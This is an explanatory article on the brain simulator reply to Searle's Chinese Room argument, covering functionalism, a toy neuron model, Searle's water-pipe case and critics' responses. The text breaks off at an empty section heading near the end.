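# The Brain Simulator Reply to the Chinese Room, with Searle's Water Pipes and Block's Chinese Nation

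## The Chinese Room, strong AI and functionalism

The brain simulator reply is an objection to the Chinese Room, a thought experiment with which the American philosopher John Searle (1932–2025) argued that running a computer program is not enough for understanding a language. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, Searle published it in 1980 in the journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, alongside comments by 27 researchers and his answers to them. Philosophers and computer scientists have debated it since. Supporters of the brain simulator reply propose a program that copies the workings of a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle responded by imagining a man turning valves on water pipes. In 1978, the philosopher Ned Block had attacked a closely related theory with a case now called Block's Chinese nation, in which the people of China stand in for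 the parts of one mind. Searle and Block had rather different worries, despite the similarity of their cases, and the difference is hard to explain without some vocabulary from the philosophy of mind.

### The room

Searle started from programs that Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale wrote in the 1970s to answer questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burnt, and he storms out of the restaurant without paying. The story doesn't say whether he ate the hamburger, but Schank's programs could answer such questions because his group had given them "scripts", which contained information about what usually happens in places like restaurants. By the end of the decade, some people in the field were claiming that programs like these understood what they read.

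To test the claim, Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. He knows no Chinese. The rules tell him how to match Chinese characters by their shapes alone, and which ones to hand out when certain others come in. Without his knowing it, the people outside call one batch a story, another the questions, the characters he hands back the answers, and the rules the program. In time he follows the rules so well, and the programmers write them so well, that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's. The people outside also send him stories and questions in English, and he answers those questions equally well because he understands them, but he understands nothing of the Chinese stories.

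The English stories matter to the case because they show the same person giving equally good answers in two languages while understanding only one. Understanding therefore cannot consist in giving good answers. This counts against the test that the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, which treats a machine as intelligent if it can pass for a human in written conversation. The idea of a person working as a computer also goes back to Turing. In 1948 he described a "paper machine" for chess, a list of instructions that someone could carry out by hand without knowing the game. Searle asked what such a person understands.

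### Strong AI and the argument against it

Searle devised the Chinese Room to argue against a thesis he named strong AI, which holds that running the right program is sufficient for having a mind. He had no objection to weak AI, which treats the computer as a powerful tool for framing and testing hypotheses about the mind. As he described them, defenders of strong AI claimed that a machine running a program like Schank's literally understands the story, and that the program explains how people understand stories. Searle did not claim that Schank himself believed this. But he could point to Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI research, who had written in 1963 that the cognition they claimed for computers was exactly the human kind.

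The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the narrow argument, the one that relies directly on the room, in three steps:

1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese such that any system that runs it thereby comes to understand Chinese.
2. Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese.
3. Therefore strong AI is false.

The conclusion follows if the premises hold. Defenders of strong AI can't drop the word "any" from the first premise. If the program produced understanding in silicon but not in a man with a rulebook, the silicon would be partly responsible for the understanding, and the program would not be sufficient by itself. The second premise rests on the thought experiment. Most critics have attacked that premise, or the assumption that Searle is the one who should understand if anyone does.

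Some of Searle's early critics objected that understanding comes in degrees and that the word has unclear boundaries. Searle agreed but said this didn't matter, because his argument needed only clear cases of understanding and of not understanding. He understood stories in English, understood them less well in French and even less in German, and didn't understand them at all in Chinese. He wrote that the computer's understanding was zero, rather than partial like his understanding of German.

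Searle accepted that machines can think, since he regarded brains as machines that think. He denied that anything thinks *solely* because it runs a certain program. He argued, in terms borrowed from linguistics, that a program has syntax, meaning rules for handling symbols by their shape, while understanding requires semantics, a grasp of what the symbols mean. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* reports that he recast the argument on this basis in 1990: programs are syntactic, minds have semantic contents, syntax by itself is not sufficient for semantics, and so programs are not sufficient for minds. The room is usually read as supporting the third claim, which is also the one that opponents are least willing to grant.

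According to the best-known objection, the systems reply, Searle is right that the man in the room does not understand Chinese, but the man is only one part of a larger system that does. That system also includes the rules, the scratch paper and the stores of symbols.

Searle answered that the man could memorize everything, do all the calculations in his head and leave the room. Everything in the system would then be in him. He would still understand no Chinese, so Searle concluded that the system would not understand it either.

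### Functionalism and multiple realizability

Strong AI is based on functionalism, a broader theory of mind that Block also targeted. Functionalists hold that a state's causal role makes it a mental state of a given kind, regardless of the material that fills the role. This role consists of what causes the state, which other states it leads to, and what behaviour it produces.

In *What is Functionalism?*, Block (1996) explains the idea with a machine that tracks whether it has received an odd or even number of 1s. The machine has two internal states, S1 and S2, and starts in S1. If it receives a 1 in S1, it outputs "odd" and goes into S2. If it receives a 1 in S2, it outputs "even" and goes back to S1, so three 1s in a row produce "odd", "even", "odd". A machine table is a list of such rules that gives an output and a next state for every combination of state and input.

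Now, what is S1? It is tempting to look for a cog in a certain position or a voltage on a wire, but the table mentions neither. All it gives is how S1 relates to inputs, to outputs and to S2, and S2 in turn has only its relations to S1 and the rest. This looks circular. Block avoids the circle by defining both states at once:

Being in S1 is the same as having the first of some pair of properties, P and Q, such that a system with P that receives a 1 answers "odd" and switches to Q, and a system with Q that receives a 1 answers "even" and switches back to P.

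The right-hand side no longer contains the names S1 and S2. It describes a pattern that only the inputs and outputs connect to anything observable. Someone could build the machine from gears and pulleys or from transistors, and both versions would have an S1. Two people could also act as the machine, each in charge of one line of the table. The same state or program can be realized in different materials, which philosophers call multiple realizability.

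Functionalists say that mental states are like S1, but with a vastly longer table. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) gives a deliberately simple version, in which pain is the state that bodily injury tends to cause and that tends to produce the belief that something is wrong with the body, a desire to be rid of the state, anxiety and, unless a stronger desire conflicts, wincing or moaning. In humans, a particular kind of nerve activity may play that role. On this view, if something quite different plays it in a Martian or an android, it is in pain too.

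Hilary Putnam, who brought multiple realizability into the philosophy of mind, used it in 1967 against the identity theory, on which each kind of mental state is a kind of brain state. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability*, he pointed to the range of animals that seem able to feel pain, from humans and birds to octopuses. If pain were one physical-chemical kind, all their nervous systems would have to share it, which Putnam thought almost certainly false. David Lewis replied in 1969 that the identity theorist need only speak of one kind of creature at a time. Pain could be one thing in humans and another in molluscs, just as the winning lottery number can differ from week to week. Lewis's point saves a modest identity theory, but it doesn't explain what human pain and octopus pain have in common that makes them both pain, a question to which functionalism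 offers an answer.

A program specifies states and transitions, much as a machine table does, and the same program can run on very different hardware. Anyone who thinks the causal roles that make up a mind are computational will therefore expect anything that runs the right program to have a mind, as strong AI holds. This is why Searle treated strong AI and functionalism as sharing one mistake. The two theses differ, however, because a functionalist can think that some of the roles that matter are not computational. The Chinese Room argument threatens that version of functionalism less directly.

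Functionalism is also more demanding than Turing's test. In *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978), Block contrasts it with behaviourism, the older theory that to have a mind is to be disposed to behave in certain ways. Behaviourism requires only the right outputs for the right inputs, while functionalism also requires the internal states to cause one another in the right pattern. So a functionalist could agree with Searle that a restaurant-story program understands nothing, on the ground that its internal states are organized nothing like those of a person who understands. Searle meant his argument to hold for any program, including one organized much more like such a person, so the restaurant program is a weak test of that claim.

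### Intentionality and qualia

According to Searle, the room lacks a mental state with intentionality, which he defines as the feature by which certain mental states are directed at, or about, objects and states of affairs in the world. This is a technical term with no special connection to doing things on purpose. Beliefs, desires and intentions have intentionality. The belief that it is raining, for example, is about the weather. Anxiety about nothing in particular lacks intentionality. The man in the room has thoughts about hamburgers when he reads the English story, but only rules about shapes when he handles the Chinese one.

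Block was mainly concerned with qualia, the felt qualities of experience, such as what it is like to be in pain or to see red. When asked what philosophers mean by such states, he borrowed Louis Armstrong's reply about jazz, that if you have to ask what it is, you will never know. In his 1978 paper, he raised a doubt about whether a system made of people would have any mental states at all, especially qualia.

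He singled them out because a belief plausibly depends a good deal on its connections with other beliefs and with action, whereas the look of red seems to be what it is regardless of what it leads to. In the 1996 article Block mentions lobotomy patients who often say that they still have pains which feel the same as before, but that they no longer mind them. If being bothersome is part of the definition of pain, these patients are contradicting themselves. Block finds what they say perfectly intelligible, which suggests that the feeling can occur without the role. The example is not decisive, since a functionalist can answer that the patients have lost part of the role and kept the rest.

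The distinction between the two notions matters here because an argument about one need not apply to the other. Someone might hold that running a program could create understanding without consciousness, or that a robot could be roughly as conscious as a dog but understand no language. Searle later linked the two. By 1992 he was writing that the mind consists of qualia "right down to the ground" (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy), and in his later summaries of the Chinese Room he discusses consciousness and intentionality together. The 1980 argument does not directly support this link, because it is about understanding Chinese.

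### From sentences to neurons

A neuron is a cell that receives signals through branching fibres called dendrites and sends signals along a longer fibre called the axon. When the signals arriving within a short time push the cell's voltage past a threshold, the neuron fires, sending a brief electrical pulse called an action potential down the axon. At most synapses, the junctions between neurons, the pulse stops at the end of the axon and causes it to release chemicals called neurotransmitters into a narrow gap. These bind to the next neuron and make it more or less likely to fire, depending on the synapse. Some synapses have much more effect than others, and their strength changes with experience, which is a large part of how brains learn.

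Nothing in Schank's program corresponds to any of this. It works on representations of stories and stored facts about restaurants, and one can still tell what each item is supposed to stand for. A native speaker of Chinese presumably reads very differently, and her reading involves billions of firings like these. Suppose Searle is right that a program that manipulates sentences does not understand Chinese. Would a program that copies the speaker's brain understand it?

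## The brain simulator reply

Some of the AI researchers who heard Searle present the Chinese Room replied that a machine would understand Chinese if it simulated a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle lists this reply third among six and attributes it to Berkeley and M.I.T. In his wording, the program simulates the sequence of neuron firings at the synapses of a native Chinese speaker's brain while she understands stories and answers questions about them. It contains no information about the world of the kind in Schank's scripts. The machine takes in stories and questions in Chinese and answers in Chinese. It might even run a whole set of programs in parallel, as brains presumably do when they process language. The researchers say this machine would surely understand the stories. They argue that anyone who denied this would also have to deny that native speakers understand them, because the researchers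 see no possible difference, at the level of the synapses, between "the program of the computer and the program of the Chinese brain".

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy groups the brain simulator reply with those whose supporters concede that the program in the original room does not create understanding, in the man or in anything else, but think that a different program would.

### The argument in steps

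Searle states the reply in a single paragraph that ends in rhetorical questions. As an argument, it goes roughly like this:

1. A native speaker of Chinese understands the stories.
2. A computer could run a program that simulates the firings at the synapses of her brain as she reads the stories and answers questions about them.
3. At the level of the synapses, nothing would then differ between the computer and her brain.
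4. If nothing differs between two systems at that level, either both understand or neither does.
5. Therefore the computer would understand the stories.

Premise 4, the parity claim, gives the reply most of its force. Supporters usually put it as a challenge: if the simulation doesn't understand, what entitles us to say that the speaker does? If the premise holds for every system, whatever it is made of, then there is a program that produces understanding in anything that runs it, as strong AI requires.

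Nobody in this debate denies premise 1. Premise 2 goes far beyond what anyone could build in 1980, but Searle doesn't contest it. In a later paper, *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, he treats "Is the mind a computer program?" and "Can the operations of the brain be simulated on a digital computer?" as separate questions. He answers no to the first, and a yes to the second would not change that.

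Premise 2 leaves out a step, because brains receive firings from the eyes rather than Chinese characters, and they produce firings that move a hand or a tongue. So the computer also needs some way to turn written characters into the firings that a reader's eyes would send, and to turn the output firings back into characters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that most supporters of the reply therefore have in mind a simulated brain inside a robot with senses, which Searle discusses separately as the combination reply.

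### A neuron with three inputs

A very small simulation makes premises 3 and 4 easier to assess. Suppose that a neuron N receives signals from three others, A, B and C. For each connection the program stores a weight, a number for how strongly a signal from that neuron pushes N towards firing. The weights are 1 for A, 2 for B and 3 for C. The program also stores a threshold for N, which is 4. At each step it adds up the weights of the inputs that have just fired, and N fires if the total is at least 4. If a, b and c equal 1 when the corresponding neuron has fired and 0 when it hasn't, the rule is:

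N fires when 1a + 2b + 3c ≥ 4.

Here are three steps:

| Step | Inputs that fire | Sum | N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A and B | 1 + 2 = 3 | stays silent |
| 2 | A and C | 1 + 3 = 4 | fires |
| 3 | B and C | 2 + 3 = 5 | fires |

When N fires, the program records a 1 for it and uses that 1 in the sums for all the neurons that N connects to. Since experience changes the strength of synapses, a program that must sustain a long conversation also needs rules for changing the weights. If a rule raises A's weight from 1 to 2, then A and B together reach 4, and N fires in the situation where it did not fire at step 1.

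A simulation of the speaker's brain would do this for billions of neurons. It could use many processors at once, or one processor that works out each neuron's sum in turn and updates all the neurons only when it has finished. Both methods produce the same firings, so although running many programs in parallel makes the machine faster and more like a brain, it doesn't obviously help the argument. Someone who thinks that understanding requires many things to happen at the same time would disagree.

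The program represents which neurons fire, how strongly each affects the next, and how much input N needs to fire. It leaves out nearly everything else about the neurons. The 3 stands for the overall effect of C's synapse on N, but the program has no entry for the neurotransmitter that crosses the gap, the receptors it binds to, or how quickly N's voltage fades afterwards. It also has no entry for hamburgers, and nobody could tell from N's weights whether N has anything to do with food.

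Programmers could add a lot of this detail. The computer scientist Dyer, in *Intentionality and Computationalism*, imagines a program that stores the shape and chemistry of every molecule in a neuron and applies the laws by which they interact. That program would be enormous, but Dyer points out that it would still be finite. It still wouldn't release any neurotransmitter, and because this is what Searle objects to, more detail of the same sort wouldn't satisfy him. The section "How much of a brain a simulation must reproduce" covers how much detail a supporter of the reply needs.

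### Are the firings all that matters?

Premise 3 has two readings. It might mean that the same numbers describe both systems, so that whenever N fires in the speaker's head, the program records a 1 for N. This is true if the simulation is good. Or it might mean that nothing differs at the synapses, which is false because only the speaker's synapses release chemicals.

The reply therefore needs the first reading, on which premise 4 makes a much stronger claim, that two systems with the same pattern of firings must either both understand or both fail to understand. So the parity claim assumes that the firings, or something the program captures along with them, are all that matters. Searle rejects this assumption. He calls what the program captures "the formal shadow cast by the sequence of synapses" and says that the actual properties of the sequences are what matter.

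There is some reason to accept the assumption. Muscles move when nerves fire, so a chemical difference that never altered any firing could not alter anything the speaker said or did. That makes it hard to see what the difference would contribute to her understanding. But this argument is not conclusive, because Searle denies that understanding consists only of what someone says and does.

Dyer defends the assumption more directly. He accepts that a simulated tornado isn't a tornado, because a tornado requires whirling air, but he argues that some things depend on how their parts are organized rather than on what the parts are made of. A church built from clay, cement or plastic bricks could still be Gothic, as long as the bricks bore the weight. Simulating information processing is itself a way of processing information, which is why a simulated pocket calculator gives real sums. Dyer concludes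 that if thought is information processing, a computer that simulates thought is actually thinking.

Dyer's argument depends on the assumption that the mind is the result of information processing. He describes this as AI's working assumption and leaves it to those who reject it to find evidence that a mind needs something more. Searle could fairly answer that people who claim a program is *sufficient* for understanding have to show that it is. Dyer's argument explains why someone who shares his view of thought should accept premise 4, but it gives Searle no reason to adopt that view.

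Even people who share Dyer's view can't accept premise 4 as it stands. Suppose someone records steps 1 to 3 and plays the recording back. N is silent, then fires, then fires again, just as before. But if B now fires alone, the recording can't respond to it, while the rule still correctly keeps N silent. Dyer makes the same point with the example of someone who videotapes all the patterns that an AI system produces and plays them on a television. He says nobody would call the television intelligent, because it lacks the physical structure that produced the patterns and that could produce an open-ended set of new ones. Searle speaks of simulating "the actual sequence of neuron firings", which a recording would also reproduce, but his opponents need a program that gets the firings right for whatever question someone asks next.

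A thought experiment in *Minds and Material Composition* goes further by keeping the neurons. It starts with a circuit that carries signals between a neuron and its neighbours and releases neurotransmitters from stores at each end, so the neurons still affect one another. In a second version, a more elaborate system controls the neuron and its neighbours from outside, making them all fire exactly when they should, but no longer because of one another. In the small example, A and C would still fire before N, but N would have fired at that moment whatever A and C did.

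If a brain run like this would no longer understand anything, a pattern of firings isn't enough for understanding, even when real neurons produce it. Functionalists can readily accept this, since they care about what causes what. They can restate premise 4 to require the same functional organization, meaning the same pattern of causal dependence among the parts. The restated premise is more plausible, but it makes premise 3 harder to establish. The computer must record the right firings, and its stored values for A and C must also stand in the right causal relation to its value for N. "What it takes to share a brain's functional organization" deals with that condition.

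Jerry Fodor, one of the main architects of the computational theory of mind, rejected premise 4 for another reason. In his 1980 comment on Searle, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he agreed that running the same program as a creature's brain isn't enough by itself to have that creature's beliefs. Fodor thought that beliefs also need the right causal connections to the world. The speaker's thoughts are about hamburgers partly because she has encountered hamburgers, and matching her synapses doesn't guarantee that the computer has any such connection. One could answer that the simulation copies a brain shaped by years of contact with the world, though it isn't clear that a copy inherits what the original's thoughts were about. Someone who believes that the mind is computational could therefore still find the brain simulator reply inadequate.

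### What entitles us to say that the speaker understands?

If the challenge is about evidence, it is easy to answer. We judge that a woman understands Chinese by talking to her, not by examining her synapses, so a match between her neural firings and a computer's takes away none of our evidence.

A supporter might answer that we could talk to the computer too, and that it would pass the same tests. But this is a different argument, which Searle calls the other minds reply. The reply holds that we know only from their behaviour that other people understand, so we should accept the same behaviour from a machine. Searle responds that he is asking what he attributes to other people when he says they have mental states, not how he knows they have them. Someone could have excellent evidence that a machine understands and still be wrong.

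So the challenge has to be about what the speaker's understanding consists in. If it consists in the pattern of firings, then anyone who denies that the computer understands must also deny that she does. But this is premise 4 again, and a conclusion that depends on the premise gives no separate reason to believe it. Searle can say that she plainly understands and the computer doesn't, so her understanding consists in something more than the pattern.

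The challenge works much better against one argument for Searle's conclusion, which is that N contains only addition and a threshold, and nothing built from such parts could understand a story. In 2002, the inventor Ray Kurzweil applied the same reasoning to brains. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued that brains work by manipulating neurotransmitter concentrations and other things that are meaningless in themselves, so an argument like Searle's would show that human brains don't understand either. Anyone who relies on the meaninglessness of the parts has to answer Kurzweil. Searle doesn't need that premise, since he holds that neurons together do produce understanding, even though he can't say how.

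Dyer applies the challenge to our own case by imagining a report in *Science* that a tiny, intelligent creature has been controlling all our neurons. The creature samples each neuron's inputs, looks up the right output in a big book of instructions, and claims to have no idea what any of this is for. Surely we would not conclude that we had never understood English. Whatever runs the neurons can be ignorant without the person being ignorant, which weakens any argument that infers a lack of understanding in the Chinese Room directly from the man's ignorance. But the example helps the brain simulator reply less than it may seem to, because the creature works on real neurons, which go on sending signals to one another inside a living head. Searle could agree that we would still understand English and add that the neurons' chemistry is the reason.

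### Does the reply abandon AI?

Before giving his main answer, Searle remarks that this is an odd reply from a supporter of AI. He had thought the point of strong AI was that we can find out how the mind works without finding out how the brain works. The mind was supposed to be related to the brain as a program is to hardware, and programmers don't need to study the chips. If AI researchers first had to know how the brain worked, he writes, "we wouldn't bother with AI".

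This is a fair comment on Schank's scripts, which had nothing to do with neurons. But the thesis that Searle set out to refute includes no condition on how anyone finds the program. Searle (1990) asks whether a machine could think just by virtue of implementing a computer program, in any substance able to carry it. The answer is yes if even one program is sufficient, and a brain simulation is still a program when it is found by studying a brain. It can run on many kinds of hardware, just as Schank's could.

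The reply gives up the idea that the right program has to work with sentences, plans and facts about restaurants. The philosopher Andy Clark willingly does the same. In a book the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, he agrees with Searle that a computer running Schank's program knows nothing about restaurants. He attributes this to the level at which the program operates, and looks for the functional description that matters at a finer grain, such as that of a neural network. Clark is still a functionalist, so moving from Schank's level to the level of neurons doesn't mean abandoning functionalism.

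Searle's charge has more force against strong AI's other claim, that the program explains how people understand. Someone could copy the speaker's weights neuron by neuron, get perfect answers in Chinese, and still not know any more about how people understand a story. The copy might be easier to experiment on than a brain, but the explanation would have to come from those experiments. So even if the brain simulator reply shows that running a program is enough for understanding, the claim about explanation needs separate support.

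### Why this program is harder to dismiss

Searle could say of Schank's program that nobody had given any reason to think he was running one like it when he read English. He can't say this about the simulation, since its programmers copied it from the brain of someone who understands Chinese. He also loses part of his answer to the systems reply. Some critics had suggested that the man who memorizes the rules contains two subsystems, one that understands English and one that understands Chinese. Searle answered that the two were "not even remotely alike", because the English one knows that the stories are about restaurants and the Chinese one knows only which squiggle follows which. But a simulation of a Chinese speaker's brain would closely resemble the brain of someone who knows what the stories are about, at least in its pattern of firings.

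The man could work out N's sum with a pencil, and after billions of such sums he would still know no Chinese, as in the original thought experiment. But his ignorance is weaker evidence here, because he is doing the work of the speaker's neurons, and none of them knows Chinese either.

Searle therefore has to claim that two systems can match in every formal respect and still differ in whether they understand, because of something the program leaves out. He identifies this as the brain's "causal properties, its ability to produce intentional states". He also allows that an artificial nervous system could think, if its neurons, axons and dendrites were sufficiently like ours. So he accepts a manufactured N that does what a neuron does, but rejects an N that exists as three weights and a threshold. To persuade anyone who doesn't already share this view, he needs a case in which the formal structure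 is plainly present and understanding is plainly absent, and his water pipes are meant to be that case.

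## Searle's water pipes

In the water-pipe case, the same man operates a large network of water pipes joined by valves instead of shuffling symbols. When he receives Chinese characters, he consults a program in English that tells him which valves to turn on and off. Each water connection corresponds to a synapse in the Chinese speaker's brain. After he has turned on all the right taps, which Searle also calls doing "all the right firings", answers in Chinese come out at the far end of the pipes.

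Searle describes the whole set-up in a few sentences. He doesn't explain how plumbing could produce written characters, but this hardly matters, since any simulated brain needs some device to turn its output into writing. A more important omission is how much of the processing the water does.

### A neuron made of plumbing

The neuron N from the previous section, which has inputs from A, B and C with weights of 1, 2 and 3 and a threshold of 4, can be modelled as a water tank. Its inlet pipes have different widths, so opening a valve for one step lets in 1 litre from A, 2 litres from B or 3 litres from C. A line on the tank wall marks 4 litres.

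If A and B fire, the tank receives 3 litres and N stays silent. If A and C fire, the water reaches the line and N fires, so the valves on the pipes from N to other tanks must open. Someone has to drain the tank after each step, or the leftover water would count towards the next firing. When experience strengthens A's synapse from 1 to 2, the man fits a wider pipe. A synapse that makes N less likely to fire needs a pipe that lets water out. If B's weight were −2, A, B and C together would leave 1 + 3 − 2 = 2 litres in the tank, and N would stay silent.

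Searle's wording suggests that the man opens the valves that lead out of N, following the program to know when. He might check the water level first, or he might just look up the next valve in the program and ignore the water, which would then flow through the tanks without affecting anything that happens next. Or a float in the tank could open the valves as soon as the water reached the line, and the man would only have to set the first valves when a question came in. These arrangements produce the same firings by different causes, and some of the objections below apply only to certain arrangements.

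### The argument in steps

Searle's reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. The man and the pipes together have the formal structure of a Chinese speaker's neuron firings.
2. The man does not understand Chinese.
3. The pipes do not understand Chinese.
4. The man and the pipes together do not understand Chinese either. He could do all the "neuron firings" in his imagination, so that the whole system was inside him, and he would still understand no Chinese.
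5. Therefore something can have the formal structure of a Chinese speaker's neuron firings without understanding Chinese.

Searle concludes that formal structure is not sufficient for the brain's causal powers, his term for whatever in the brain produces understanding. If he is right, the parity claim in the brain simulator reply is false.

The first step is true by stipulation, and few people would say that the man alone or the pipes alone understand Chinese. The argument depends almost entirely on step 4. Searle calls the idea that the man and the pipes together understand Chinese "absurd", but he also argues against it.

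### From the parts to the whole

Step 4 does not follow from steps 2 and 3 alone. In *The Curious Case of the Chinese Gym*, Jack Copeland (1993) gives the example of Bill, a cleaner who has never sold pyjamas to Korea. It doesn't follow that the company he works for has never done so. Likewise, we can't infer directly from the man's ignorance of Chinese whether the system he is part of understands it.

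Copeland thinks that a computer running Schank's program understands nothing, and objects only that Searle's premises don't prove it. Robert Damper, in *The Chinese Room Argument: Dead but Not Yet Buried*, criticizes a later version of the example, in which a clerk has no taxable assets in Japan but his organization might. Damper says that company law creates organizations so that they can own things on people's behalf, and that the Chinese Room has nothing comparable. He is right about the difference, but Copeland needs only one case in which the parts lack a property and the whole has it. Examples about companies can't settle whether understanding is such a property.

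Searle's best answer is that he never denied understanding to a whole because its parts lacked it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett accused him of doing so when they exchanged letters in The New York Review of Books in 1982. Dennett suggested that readers picture the man together with the Library of Congress and its staff instead of a few "bits of paper". Searle replied that he accepted the distinction between levels. He pointed out that molecules make water liquid and tables solid, and that liquidity and solidity are real features of the larger thing. He thinks neurons produce mental states in much the same way. His objection was that neither the man nor the system has any way of attaching meaning to the Chinese symbols.

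This answer works better for the original room than for the pipes. Nothing in a rulebook for matching shapes seems to connect the Chinese word for hamburger with hamburgers. But the pipes copy the brain of a woman who knows what the word means, and they have a counterpart for every neural connection she uses when she reads it. Searle therefore has to say that the formal structure of those connections is not enough to give the word its meaning, but that is the conclusion he wanted the pipes to support.

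### What a person cannot do

Searle's actual argument for step 4 is the one about imagination. He used the same move against the systems reply, when he had the man memorize the rulebook. Copeland points out that this move assumes that the system would then be part of the man, and that if the man cannot understand Chinese, no part of him can. The second assumption generalizes to the principle that no part of a person can do what the person cannot do.

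Copeland thinks the principle is false and offers a counterexample. Fanatical AI researchers kidnap a man, strap him to a couch, and imprint a program on a small area of his cortex without harming his other abilities. Wires connect his skull to a keyboard and a screen. The program proves theorems in tense logic, the logic of statements about past and future, and the proofs appear on the screen as the man watches, bewildered. A part of the man can therefore prove theorems that he can't prove himself.

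Searle could save the principle by insisting that the man can prove the theorems because part of his brain does, but he would then have to dismiss the man's sincere denial. Searle's own argument relies on the same kind of denial, when the man with the pipes in his head says he understands no Chinese.

A better answer would be that the patch of cortex doesn't understand the theorems either. It "proves" them only in the sense that a pocket calculator adds, so the example refutes the principle for proving but not for understanding. Copeland sees little hope for restricting the principle this way, because he thinks the same problem arises for any ability whenever a part of someone sends its output straight to the outside world. His example doesn't establish this, since it doesn't show that the patch understands anything. But Searle is the one who needs the principle, and it isn't obvious why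 understanding should be an exception. Damper finds the kidnapping wildly implausible, but that is a strange objection to make on Searle's behalf, since Searle's own example of a man with a brain's worth of water pipes in his head is also implausible.

John McCarthy (1980), in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"*, calls the man Mr. Hyde and the process he carries out in his head Dr. Jekyll. Everyone agrees that Hyde doesn't understand Chinese, but McCarthy holds that Jekyll does if the process meets certain other conditions for understanding. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Cole and Ned Block both compare the case to multiple personality, with two people in one head.

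Cole supports this by considering what the system would say in an ordinary conversation. If someone asks in Chinese how tall it is or what it had for breakfast, the answers won't be the man's. The point is especially strong for a simulated brain, because the answers would presumably fit the height, breakfast and opinions of the woman whose brain supplied the pattern, and the man might know none of these things about her. So if anyone understands the questions, it isn't him, and we would expect his ignorance whether or not somebody else understands.

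Searle would say that the argument depends entirely on the "if". He thinks a system could answer fluently without understanding, so fluent answers can't show that a second person exists. The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose also finds it very implausible that a man's calculations could bring about an understanding that doesn't affect his own consciousness. Many people will share that reaction, but Searle's step 4 was supposed to give a reason for rejecting the idea of a second mind, not just a reaction to it.

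### Doing the firings in imagination

Moving the pipes into the man's head also changes how one neuron's firing causes another's. When A and C fire in the real pipes, their water raises the level in N's tank. In the imagined version, the man remembers that A and C have fired, adds 1 and 3, and pictures N firing. No pipe runs from A to N, and every connection depends on the same memory, attention and knowledge of arithmetic. Someone can block the real pipe from A without affecting the one from C, but if the man loses concentration, all the imagined neurons stop firing.

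The man has kept the causal arrangement of the pipes in one respect. As long as he follows the rule, what he records for N depends on what he has recorded for A, B and C. His memory that A and C have fired causes him to picture N firing, and if he had remembered that only B had fired, he would have pictured N silent. In another respect he has replaced the arrangement, because the links between the neurons are no longer separate physical things.

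Defenders of strong AI can't object much to the replacement. An ordinary computer with one processor also does every calculation in the same circuits, and they want to say that such a computer understands. If using a shared processor destroys what matters about the brain, it does so in a computer too. This is Searle's best answer here, and it is a good one against anyone who claims that the program is sufficient for understanding however it is run.

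The appeal to imagined pipes is less effective against someone who thinks that the physical arrangement matters, and who says that the real pipes might understand even though the imagined ones don't. Searle has to infer that the real pipes lack understanding from the fact that the man who simulates them lacks it. But he himself warns against confusing a simulation with the real thing, and notes that a simulated rainstorm leaves nobody drenched. It doesn't follow that real rain is dry. Copeland raises the same objection to a later argument of Searle's about neural networks. He adds that the inference is valid if the process is a computation and the simulation is exact, since an exact simulation of a computation is that computation. So the imagined pipes count against people who hold that understanding is computation, but they give others little reason to think the real pipes lack understanding.

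Jerry Fodor objected in another way, arguing in 1991 that a system runs a program only if each symbol is the immediate cause of its effect, with nobody in between. On this view, the man who imagines the firings isn't running the program that the Chinese speaker's brain runs. Neither is the man who turns every valve by hand, because he stands between A's water and N's firing. Searle called this "perhaps the most desperate" of the criticisms, since Fodor seemed to be saying that the man fails to carry out the steps precisely because he means to. Fodor was asking whether the man's set-up works as the brain does, and a neuron doesn't consult a rulebook to find out whether to fire. Still, it sounds odd to say that someone who works through a sum on paper isn't really doing the sum. Fodor's objection doesn't apply to pipes with floats, because the water in one tank directly causes the next valves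 to open.

### Are the pipes merely formal?

Searle says the example shows that "all the formal properties" can be "carved off from the relevant neurobiological causal properties". This makes the pipes sound like an abstract diagram, but they are physical objects, and the water in them pushes things. Several critics, including Dennett and the philosopher David Chalmers, have made a similar point about computers: a running program, unlike one sitting on a shelf, is a physical process with physical effects.

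Chalmers parodies Searle's reasoning by arguing that recipes are purely syntactic, syntax isn't sufficient for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe isn't sufficient for making a cake. The conclusion is absurd because following a recipe involves real flour and a real oven. In a 1982 letter, Dennett gives the example of a program that runs an oil refinery, which actually controls the refinery rather than simulating control. He calls such abilities "control powers" and reports that Searle had admitted in conversation that a suitably fast contraption of beer cans could in principle have all the control powers of a human brain. Dennett asks what other causal powers of the brain could matter to the mind, and where their effects would show up.

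Searle can agree that the pipes are physical. In 1980 he had already argued that a formal model has no causal powers except the power, when something realizes it, to produce the next stage of the process. Any other effect of a particular realization is irrelevant to the model, since the same model could run on something that lacks that effect. Wet floors, for example, are an effect of the water, not the program. This also suggests a reply to the cake example, since a recipe makes a cake only with the right ingredients, and someone who follows it faithfully with clay doesn't make one.

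Searle replied to Dennett that two systems can have the same outward effects but work on different principles, as a steam locomotive and an electric one can pull the same train at the same speed. The comparison helps him against the claim that matching behaviour is enough. It is less useful against the brain simulator reply, whose supporters try to copy the inner workings as well. If the pipes have floats, water from A and C makes N fire, much as signals from A and C do in the brain. The example therefore changes the material but keeps a pattern of causes, not just a bare form, and functionalists think that pattern is what matters.

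Searle also calls water pipes "the wrong kind of stuff" for intentionality, along with the small stones and toilet paper from which someone could build a computer. Yet in the same paper he allows that Martians might have intentionality with brains made of different stuff, and he calls this an empirical question. He may well be right about water pipes, but nobody has tested whether they could have intentionality. If the question is open for Martian chemistry, he needs a reason for ruling them out other than how silly they sound.

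### Pipes without the man

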